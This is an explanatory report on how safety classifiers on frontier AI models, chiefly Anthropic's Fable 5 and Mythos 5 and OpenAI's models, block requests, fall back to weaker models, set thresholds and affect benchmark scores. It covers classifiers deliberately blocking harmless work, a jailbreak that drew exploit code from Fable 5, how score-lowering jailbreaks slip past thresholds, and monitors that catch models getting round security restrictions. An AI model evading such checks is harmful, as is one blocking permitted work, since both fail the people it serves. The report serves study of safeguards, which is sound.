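# Safety classifiers on frontier AI models: their effect on users and on benchmark scores

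## What safety classifiers are and why one model is released in two versions

A safety classifier is an automated system that checks the requests people send to an AI model and the model's responses, and can stop the model from answering. Developers put classifiers on frontier models, the most capable of their time, to keep people from using the models to break into computer networks or make biological weapons. Classifiers sometimes mistake ordinary questions for dangerous ones, so a patient asking about a lab result or a programmer fixing a bug may get no answer, or an answer from a weaker model.

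In June 2026, Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public and has strong classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those classifiers switched off, and only vetted organisations can use it. Because the two differ only in their safeguards, comparing them is an unusually direct way to see what classifiers change.

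### A model that declines and a classifier that blocks

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which determine how the model responds to text. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This training adjusts the weights so that the model itself writes a refusal when someone asks for ransomware.

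A safety classifier is separate from the main model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect, during a conversation, when a user asks for something potentially harmful or when the model produces it, and then block the response. They can block a response even if the main model would have answered in full.

Both events count as refusals because the user gets no answer. If a different, less capable model answers the blocked request instead, the event is called a fallback. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged Fable 5 request normally falls back to a model from the company's Opus line, and the app notifies the user.

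Anthropic can retrain a classifier without changing the model's weights, as it did twice for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, once for cybersecurity and once for biology. It can also switch a classifier off for one customer and leave it on for another. A trained tendency to decline is harder to remove for only some customers because it is part of the weights. The developer would have to train a second version of the model, as Anthropic does for its own risk testing, which uses a "helpful-only" variant without the usual harmlessness safeguards.

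The two layers can also differ in how strict they are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the launch, reports that the model itself very rarely refused harmless prompts in tests covering the company's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But Anthropic warned in its launch announcement that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. So when Fable 5 blocks a request, the model itself may well have been willing to answer it.

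Anthropic uses both because neither is reliable alone. People find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a safeguard, but a jailbreak that works on the model may still trigger the classifier. Anthropic also uses access controls and after-the-fact monitoring, and calls the combination "defense in depth".

### Why cybersecurity, biology and chemistry

These fields contain a lot of dual-use knowledge, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic gives the example of scanning a codebase for vulnerabilities, the flaws an attacker could exploit. A company's security team does this to fix its software, but an attacker does it as the first step of a break-in, and both may type the same request.

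Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on the toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks all biology that looks dangerous will also block medical work, and people who mean harm can present their work as ordinary research.

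Libraries already contain plenty of dual-use knowledge, so developers worry about uplift, which is help toward serious harm that a person could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. Repeating a textbook gives little uplift, but a model that does the work of a skilled specialist may give a lot.

The evidence for uplift is fairly concrete in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic found that a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two risk tiers for cyberattacks, which covers models that still need human input to complete a large operation. It still added the classifiers because the model had done so well on its tests.

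The *System Card* reports a biology exercise in plant science, chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Anthropic paired each of six PhD biologists with an expert in using language models and gave the pairs 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

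The experiment was small, and every pair had the model, so nobody knows how the generalists would have done without it. The 72.5 days is also a judgement rather than a measurement. A separate chemistry trial compared seven chemists using the model with three using only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift there too, though the model made arithmetic errors and could not solve the problems of scaling up production.

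Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 cannot yet replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic did most of this testing itself, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. The assessment explains why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

Fable 5's classifiers also cover attempts at distillation (copying the model's abilities into a competing model) and work on building frontier AI systems. These restrictions exist for separate reasons and affect fewer people.

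### Two kinds of error

A classifier can wrongly block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Suppose 1,000 requests reach a model and 20 of them are harmful. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 18 | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Harmless requests | 49 (false positives) | 931 | 980 |
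| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of *harmless* requests that the classifier blocks, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. It is easy to confuse with the share of *all* requests that the classifier blocks (67 out of 1,000, or 6.7%) and the share of *blocks* that are mistaken (49 out of 67, or 73%). The share of mistaken blocks is so high because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so even a 5% error rate among them produces more blocks than the 20 harmful requests could. Harmful requests are probably even rarer in real traffic, in which case a larger share of an equally accurate classifier's blocks would be mistaken.

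The balance between the two errors depends on the threshold, the level of suspicion above which the classifier blocks a request. Raising the threshold might reduce the number of harmless requests blocked to 10, a false-positive rate of about 1%, but the classifier might then miss 6 of the 20 harmful requests instead of 2. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. Only a better classifier can reduce both errors at once. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to err heavily on the side of blocking, so it also stops some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin.

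Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger on average in less than 5% of sessions. This is a fallback rate per session, and a session may contain many requests. It counts both justified and mistaken blocks, so it is not a false-positive rate, and nobody can calculate one from it without knowing which blocked requests were harmless.

People can also disagree about what "harmless" means. In its August post on biology, Anthropic describes a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope of what it is meant to catch. Professional virology is inside that scope because it is dual-use, so blocking a vaccine researcher's legitimate work does not count as a false positive under this definition. It does count as one under the definition used in the table, because the researcher's request was harmless.

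### One set of weights, two releases

Anthropic first dealt with the risk by restricting access. In April 2026 it gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, once it had classifiers that it considered strong enough for a public release, it launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners, at the same price. The *System Card* describes the two as configurations of one new model, with the same weights.

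Anthropic saw the alternative as holding the model back until the classifiers were more precise, which would have taken weeks or months in biology. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model. The early release gave people who write code or analyse contracts the new model sooner, but biologists bore much of the burden.

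Mythos still has some safeguards, and which ones are lifted depends on the user. The Glasswing partners received the model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a separate arrangement for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity ones still in place. This practice of vetting users and then relaxing some of the safeguards for them is called trusted access. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar arrangement for its models with strong cybersecurity skills.

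Fable has changed several times since its launch, and a statement about "Fable" may hold for one date and fail for another:

- 9 June 2026: Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 12 June 2026: Anthropic suspends both models for all users after a US government order.
- 1 July 2026: Fable 5 returns worldwide, with a stricter cybersecurity classifier.
- 7 August 2026: Anthropic announces a narrower biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests.
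- 1 September 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5.1, which users may employ to find software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them.
- 9 November 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2, at a lower price.

The suspension was over a disputed false negative. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other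 public models could find the same flaws.

Anthropic changed the classifier anyway. The new one blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

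Later changes mostly reduced how often the classifiers intervene. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* links the September release to complaints from developers, some of whom wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of the company's coding tool to expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still describes one underlying model in two versions, with strong safeguards on the public version and an application process for the other.

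### What a benchmark score is taken to mean

People usually judge how good a model is by its results on capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507 tasks, each of which asks the model to reproduce a known vulnerability in an open-source program from a general description of the weakness. The score is the percentage of tasks the model gets right on its first attempt. Developers publish a table of such results with each release, and readers tend to take the headline score, the one number quoted for each benchmark, as a measure of both what the model can do and what a customer will get.

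A safeguards-off score comes from the underlying model with its classifiers disabled, while a deployed score comes from the product as the public receives it, with the classifiers running and any fallback in effect. The two scores are close for a model without blocking classifiers, but they can differ widely for Fable 5. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't fire, and about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 where they do.

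Both kinds of score can appear in one table. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current model, the column headed "Fable 5.2" has three rows, two on cybersecurity and one on protein design, where the only score is for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic labels these scores as Mythos 5.2's, but someone who skims the column and subscribes to Fable for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) has read the score of a model they cannot use, and many of their requests will go to Opus 4.8. Readers therefore need to know which model answers a given user's requests and which model a given score measures.

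## Tracing what happens to a flagged request

Suppose a security engineer finds a flaw in their company's web server and asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for it, to convince a manager that the flaw is serious. Writing exploits is dual-use work, so Fable 5 very probably won't answer. Instead, the engineer will get a reply from Opus 4.8 or no reply at all, depending partly on whether they sent the request through Anthropic's app or from a program.

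### The first check: a probe

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, a model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. The activations reflect what the text is about, so a developer can detect dangerous content by applying a small formula, called a probe, to them. In Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic runs a probe on all traffic.

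Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system on which Anthropic based this design. Their probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The estimated probability that an exchange is harmful is

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. The sum inside the brackets is called a logit. A positive logit points toward harm and a negative one away from it, and the function σ turns the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. Training the probe means finding values of w and b that separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

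The probe needs very little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations to answer the request. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

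Training a probe is difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token while the model is still writing. A conversation might start with ordinary chemistry homework and turn to nerve agents later. Simple training would teach the probe to score the homework as harmful too, because the whole exchange is labeled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that the probe could score a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged the logits over 16 tokens at a time, because otherwise one odd word could trigger a flag, and a single flag is enough to cut off the rest of an answer.

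In a test on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons-related information, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A probe that blocked requests on its own would therefore be effective and use little compute, but it would frustrate many scientists by blocking their harmless requests.

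### The second check and the joint verdict

Only when the probe flags an exchange does the system pass it to a second classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic trained for this purpose. The probe's score and the second classifier's score together determine whether the system blocks the exchange.

Since a flag from the probe only leads to a closer look, the developer can make the probe oversensitive with little effect on users. Cunningham and colleagues tested their system in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, which cleared about 99% of it, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal.

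These figures are for a filter aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's classifiers cover much broader subjects, so its figures will differ.

The system combines the second classifier's score with the probe's rather than using it alone. In the Sonnet 4.5 system, the final score was 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the system blocks any score above 0 and that the probe's logit is 2. If the classifier's logit is −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the exchange, even though the larger model rated it as more likely harmless. If the classifier's logit is −4, the final score is −0.7 and the system allows the answer. Fable 5 also combines the two results, though it may use different weights.

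The probe, a simple formula, gets slightly more weight than the language model because the two tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on jailbreak attempts and found that the probe agreed less with a language-model classifier than two such classifiers agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

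The classifier in this design scores the prompt first, then scores the response in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time together with the conversation so far. A block can therefore come partway through an answer or late in a long task. Anthropic ran Fable 5's cyber safeguards on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Our engineer might see Fable 5 make good progress on the server's code before losing access to the model.

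### Where the design came from

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of putting a low-compute filter before a high-compute one to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images. In that work, a low-compute first layer quickly rejected most of the candidates.

Anthropic's own version began with *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules in ordinary language that says which content is allowed and which is not. A rule might allow explanations of how vaccines work, for instance, and forbid instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen in bulk. Anthropic turns the rules into a classifier in three steps:

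1. A language model receives the rules and writes many example prompts and responses, some on the allowed side and some on the forbidden side.
2. Each example gets a label, harmful or harmless.
3. Anthropic trains the classifier on the labelled examples.

If the company wants to cover a new danger or stop blocking something harmless, it can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. But the classifier learns from the examples rather than applying the rules, so it can still misjudge requests near the line between allowed and blocked if the examples cover them badly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest generating examples near that line to reduce false positives in future.

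For Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules. It altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, then repeatedly added new attacks from automated systems that try to defeat the safeguards. It also gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks that the model does by itself, because it considers these the route to widespread abuse. The engineer's exploit could easily turn into such a task.

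The 2025 system used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it increased the compute needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The response classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could not interpret an answer in code words whose meaning depended on the question. Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the response together with the prompt. This stopped more attacks but used 50% more compute than the pair, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

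| Design | Computing cost of the safeguard (older design = 100) |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 |
| Small language model first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 |
| Probe first, language model for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 |

The third design still used about 77% of its compute on the first stage, because even a small language model needs a lot of compute when it has to process everything. Replacing that model with a probe removed most of the remaining compute. Some of the earlier savings came from newer classifier models and better engineering rather than the two-stage design.

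The 3.5% figure compares the newest safeguard's cost with the older safeguard's cost, not with the cost of running Claude itself. If the older safeguard added 23% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 system did, the newest one would add a little under 1%, which is low enough that a company can afford to screen every request.

### What the user sees

If the verdict is to block, what happens next depends on the surface, meaning the product or interface through which the request arrived. The table below shows the arrangements Anthropic set out when it launched Fable 5. The API is the interface other companies' programs use to send requests to Claude.

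| Surface | What happens to the blocked request | How the user finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | The most recent Opus model answers it | A notice names the model |
| API, by default | Nobody answers it | The response gives a reason, with a category |
| API, if the developer has turned on server-side fallback | A designated fallback model answers it | The response data records the fallback |
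| Some other Claude interfaces | The most recent Opus model answers it, and the user cannot change this | The system emits a "session event" |

A developer can also write their own code to catch the refusal and send the request to another model. The developer therefore decides how the program handles a refusal. A person using a company's chatbot built on Fable 5 may see an error message, no answer, or an answer from another model, and may not learn that a classifier was involved.

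Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives more detail, but it covers Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, later models with their own fallbacks, so some of its rules may not hold for Fable 5. On these later models, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Something in a document can therefore trigger a fallback even when the user's question about it is harmless.

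After a fallback, the app keeps using the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still part of the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to reword the message or send it to a weaker model.

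The fallback model, Opus 4.8, has its own safeguards, and if it also blocks the request, the user gets no answer. This may well happen to our engineer, since writing exploits is one of the main things the cyber safeguards are meant to block. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic recommended using Opus 4.8 for such work, with approval from its Cyber Verification Program, a form of trusted access. Some blocks have no fallback. On Opus 5 and 5.5, the classifiers stop any request that looks like distillation, such as one for the model's hidden reasoning.

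People who pay by usage may also pay for a block. If a classifier stops an Opus 5 or 5.5 request before any output appears, Anthropic charges nothing in the cybersecurity category but does charge in biology, distillation and frontier AI development. Anthropic says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards and that its classifiers make the fewest false positives in those three categories. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked might still object to the charge. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the output already written. In either case, the customer also pays for any fallback answer, at the weaker model's rate.

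A blocked API request to Opus 5 or 5.5 returns the HTTP status code 200, which normally means success. The refusal appears only in a field that gives the reason the model stopped, so a program that checks only for error codes will treat the refusal as a normal, perhaps empty, answer.

### The safeguard that users could not see

All of these arrangements leave some trace of the block, but for the first two days after Fable 5's launch, one safeguard did not. It covered work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. When it fired, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer worse. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of its 319-page *System Card*, calling the intervention "not visible to the user". Anthropic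 estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic said the restriction was for safety. It worried that Claude would speed up other developers' work on systems as risky as its own, possibly without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the people most willing to break the terms would ignore the ban, so it wanted a technical barrier. These concerns don't by themselves explain why the safeguard should be secret. Secrecy does have a practical use, because someone who doesn't know they have triggered a classifier has no reason to reword the request and try again.

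Critics objected within hours, and Goldman quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Howard thought the frontier would advance anyway, with power in fewer hands. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions would hold back research on diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's.

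The estimate that 0.03% of requests would receive a weakened answer did little to resolve the complaint about secrecy, because users could not tell which answers had been weakened. Anyone working on AI training who got a poor answer from Fable 5 had to wonder whether the model had failed or Anthropic had intervened, and someone testing the model would have recorded the weakened answers as its real performance.

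Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. On 11 June, Anthropic revised the *System Card* to describe a safeguard that, like the others, falls back to an Opus model.

This addressed the secrecy but largely did not address Howard's and Neyshabur's objections, because the restriction stayed in place. Anthropic says the restriction is narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. The company has since added similar classifiers to Opus 5.5, with a visible fallback to Opus 5.

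### How OpenAI's safeguards compare

OpenAI also uses a fast first check and a slower second one for its models Sol, Terra and Luna, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). But its first check is a classifier that determines only whether a message is about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry. If it is, the message goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that compares the response with a list of threats and blocks the response if it falls into a high-risk category.

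Cunningham and colleagues point out that their first stage looks for jailbreak attempts, while OpenAI's looks for a topic. Recognising a topic is easier, but a student's question about cell division then routinely goes to the second check. Whether the student gets an answer depends almost entirely on the safety reasoner.

Sol and Terra, the two stronger models, also have activation classifiers, which work on the same principle as Anthropic's probe. If the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the system pauses sending text to the user and runs a separate check. It then either blocks the rest or lets the text continue, so a user with a harmless request may notice only a delay.

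On a test set that OpenAI filled with hard or borderline examples, the whole system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. Because of that selection, the figures don't show what share of harmful requests gets through in ordinary use.

After a block, ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, let the user retry the prompt on a less capable model, whereas Claude's apps switch to one by default. OpenAI says it added this option because Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, which also gets in the way of harmless users.

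If an account repeatedly triggers OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI may review the account, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend the account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

Starting with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a user's account also affects how the model itself behaves. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the model to decline a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Two people can therefore send Astra the same prompt and get different results, even if no classifier blocks either request.

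Astra also came with a monitor for unauthorised actions by the model itself, such as getting around a security restriction to finish a task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop suspicious activity. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. Through the API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this can interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

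The latest models in the line, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on 17 November. OpenAI adjusted what both models refuse after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra found that refusals can depend heavily on the classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of the model with the same weights but different safeguards. One test used a set of requests for help evading biological screening. An early version rarely refused them with the biology classifiers off, but every version refused them throughout the testing with the full production safeguards on. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set even with the classifiers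 off.

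## Setting the threshold and why harmless requests are blocked on purpose

A classifier scores each exchange, and the developer must choose the score at which the system starts blocking. Training alone can't determine this threshold, because the right choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Banks face the same problem with card payments. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate.

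### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful, given everything the classifier can detect. Blocking it is a mistake if it is harmless, which has a probability of 1 − p. Call the cost of that mistake C_block. Allowing it is a mistake if it is harmful, and that costs C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

- blocking: (1 − p) × C_block
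- allowing: p × C_miss

The system should block when blocking has the lower expected cost, that is, when (1 − p) × C_block < p × C_miss. Adding p × C_block to both sides gives C_block < p × (C_block + C_miss), so the rule is to block when

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

The system should block a request when the probability that it is harmful exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends only on how bad it is to miss a harmful request relative to blocking a harmless one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%, so the system should block even a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

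The consequences of a mistake can also differ from one request to another. With the illustrative costs in Elkan's paper, a bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, but a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. An AI developer can likewise block a virology question on weaker evidence than a coding question, if failing to block a harmful biology request could do more damage.

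Fallback lowers C_block, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic called a fallback to Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal" when it launched Fable 5. Suppose an outright refusal does 10 units of harm to a harmless user, a fallback does 2, and a miss does 100,000 units of harm overall. The threshold is then about 1 in 10,000 with refusals and about 1 in 50,000 with fallback, so a developer that offers fallback can justify blocking requests that are a fifth as likely to be harmful. The threshold should be higher for API customers who haven't turned fallback on, because each mistaken block harms them more.

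However, a harmful request that falls back to the weaker model may also get an answer. With fallback, C_miss should include only the extra harm from the stronger model's answer. If the weaker model would give an attacker the same help, blocking prevents no harm, and the formula gives a threshold of 100%.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

Suppose a million requests reach a model and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

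| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 blocks are correct, which is under 2%, but the classifier may still be worth using. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the 95 correct blocks prevent 950,000 units of harm, while the wrongful blocks cause about 5,000. The classifier would do more harm than good only if a miss were less than about 53 times as bad as a wrongful block.

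A developer with those costs might want to block many more requests. Suppose a lower threshold would catch four of the five remaining harmful requests but block another 30,000 harmless ones. About 1 in 7,500 of the new blocks would be correct, which is above the 1 in 10,001 needed to make blocking worthwhile. The false-positive rate would rise from 0.5% to 3.5%, and fewer than 1 in 300 of all blocks would be correct. Users would reasonably find that many mistaken blocks absurd, even though they follow from the developer's costs.

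*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes a similar calculation for systems that detect break-ins to computer networks. Its example network produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from attacks. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, about 2% are correct. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms that were so often false. When a classifier blocks requests automatically, nobody has to respond to its alarms, so the false ones burden users instead.

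Current detectors still have this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One scored 0.879 on AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was low enough to catch 80% of them, the detector gave about 12 false alerts for every true one. It flagged about 12% of ordinary harmless cases, but 39% of the harmless cases that were hardest to tell from attacks. People whose normal work looks suspicious can therefore be flagged much more often than the overall false-positive rate suggests.

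### From a formula to a setting

The formula works only if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that a cost-based threshold is optimal for a calibrated classifier, which is one where, for example, about 1% of the requests scored at 1% are harmful. Otherwise the developer has to correct the scores or find a threshold by testing. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes one way to test, which is to try many thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

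Scores are often badly calibrated for real traffic because training sets contain a much higher proportion of harmful examples than real traffic does. Elkan derives a correction for this. If half of the training examples are harmful but only 1 in 10,000 real requests is, a real request that scores 50% has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. So a company that blocks every request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful might simply have set its classifier's threshold to 50%.

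Calibration is hard to check at such low probabilities. If 10,000 requests each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the expected number of harmful requests is one, and reviewers might overlook it. C_miss is even harder to estimate, since nobody has data on how often a chatbot's answer leads to a biological attack.

A developer can avoid estimating how bad each kind of error is by deciding what share of harmless requests it is willing to block, then measuring how many harmful ones the classifier catches at that setting. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares classifiers this way, allowing each to flag at most 5% of safe items. The best one caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. A classifier with a good overall score can still perform poorly at the threshold a developer needs. A DeepSeek model almost matched the best classifier on requests by F1, which combines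 the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct, but it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests under the 5% limit.

Such a limit also holds only for the kind of traffic the developer used to set it. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the same thresholds flagged 1% of messages from one public collection of chatbot conversations but between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from another. An unchanged classifier's false-positive rate can double if the model attracts new kinds of users.

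### What falls in the safety margin

Anthropic explains its choice for Fable 5 in words and diagrams rather than probabilities. In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity tasks its classifiers are meant to block, in four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
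| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though the classifiers block some by mistake |

The safety margin consists mostly of low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones. Anthropic would prefer to allow many of these but blocks them so that fewer high-risk requests get through. To stop people from writing exploits, for example, a company may also have to stop some who only want to find simple bugs, because the two requests can look alike.

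Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch because it considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and so unusually attractive to attackers. A more capable model raises C_miss, which lowers the threshold. Anthropic gave the same reason for choosing a wider margin for Fable 5.1 in September, after the model's cyber capabilities had improved again. Fable 5.1 still had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but its classifiers were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

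The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks. For example, a classifier might score requests from 0 to 100, with dangerous requests scoring at least 60, and someone might find a way of wording requests that lowers their scores by 15. A dangerous request that drops from 60 to 45 would get past a classifier that blocks everything above 50, but not one that blocks everything above 20. With the lower threshold, the new wording only gets a request through if it originally scored between 20 and 35, and those requests are probably harmless.

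A large enough reduction in the score would get a harmful request past any margin. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. Minor ones reach only the margin or ambiguous requests, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole range of dangerous behaviours. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported Fable 5 jailbreak minor.

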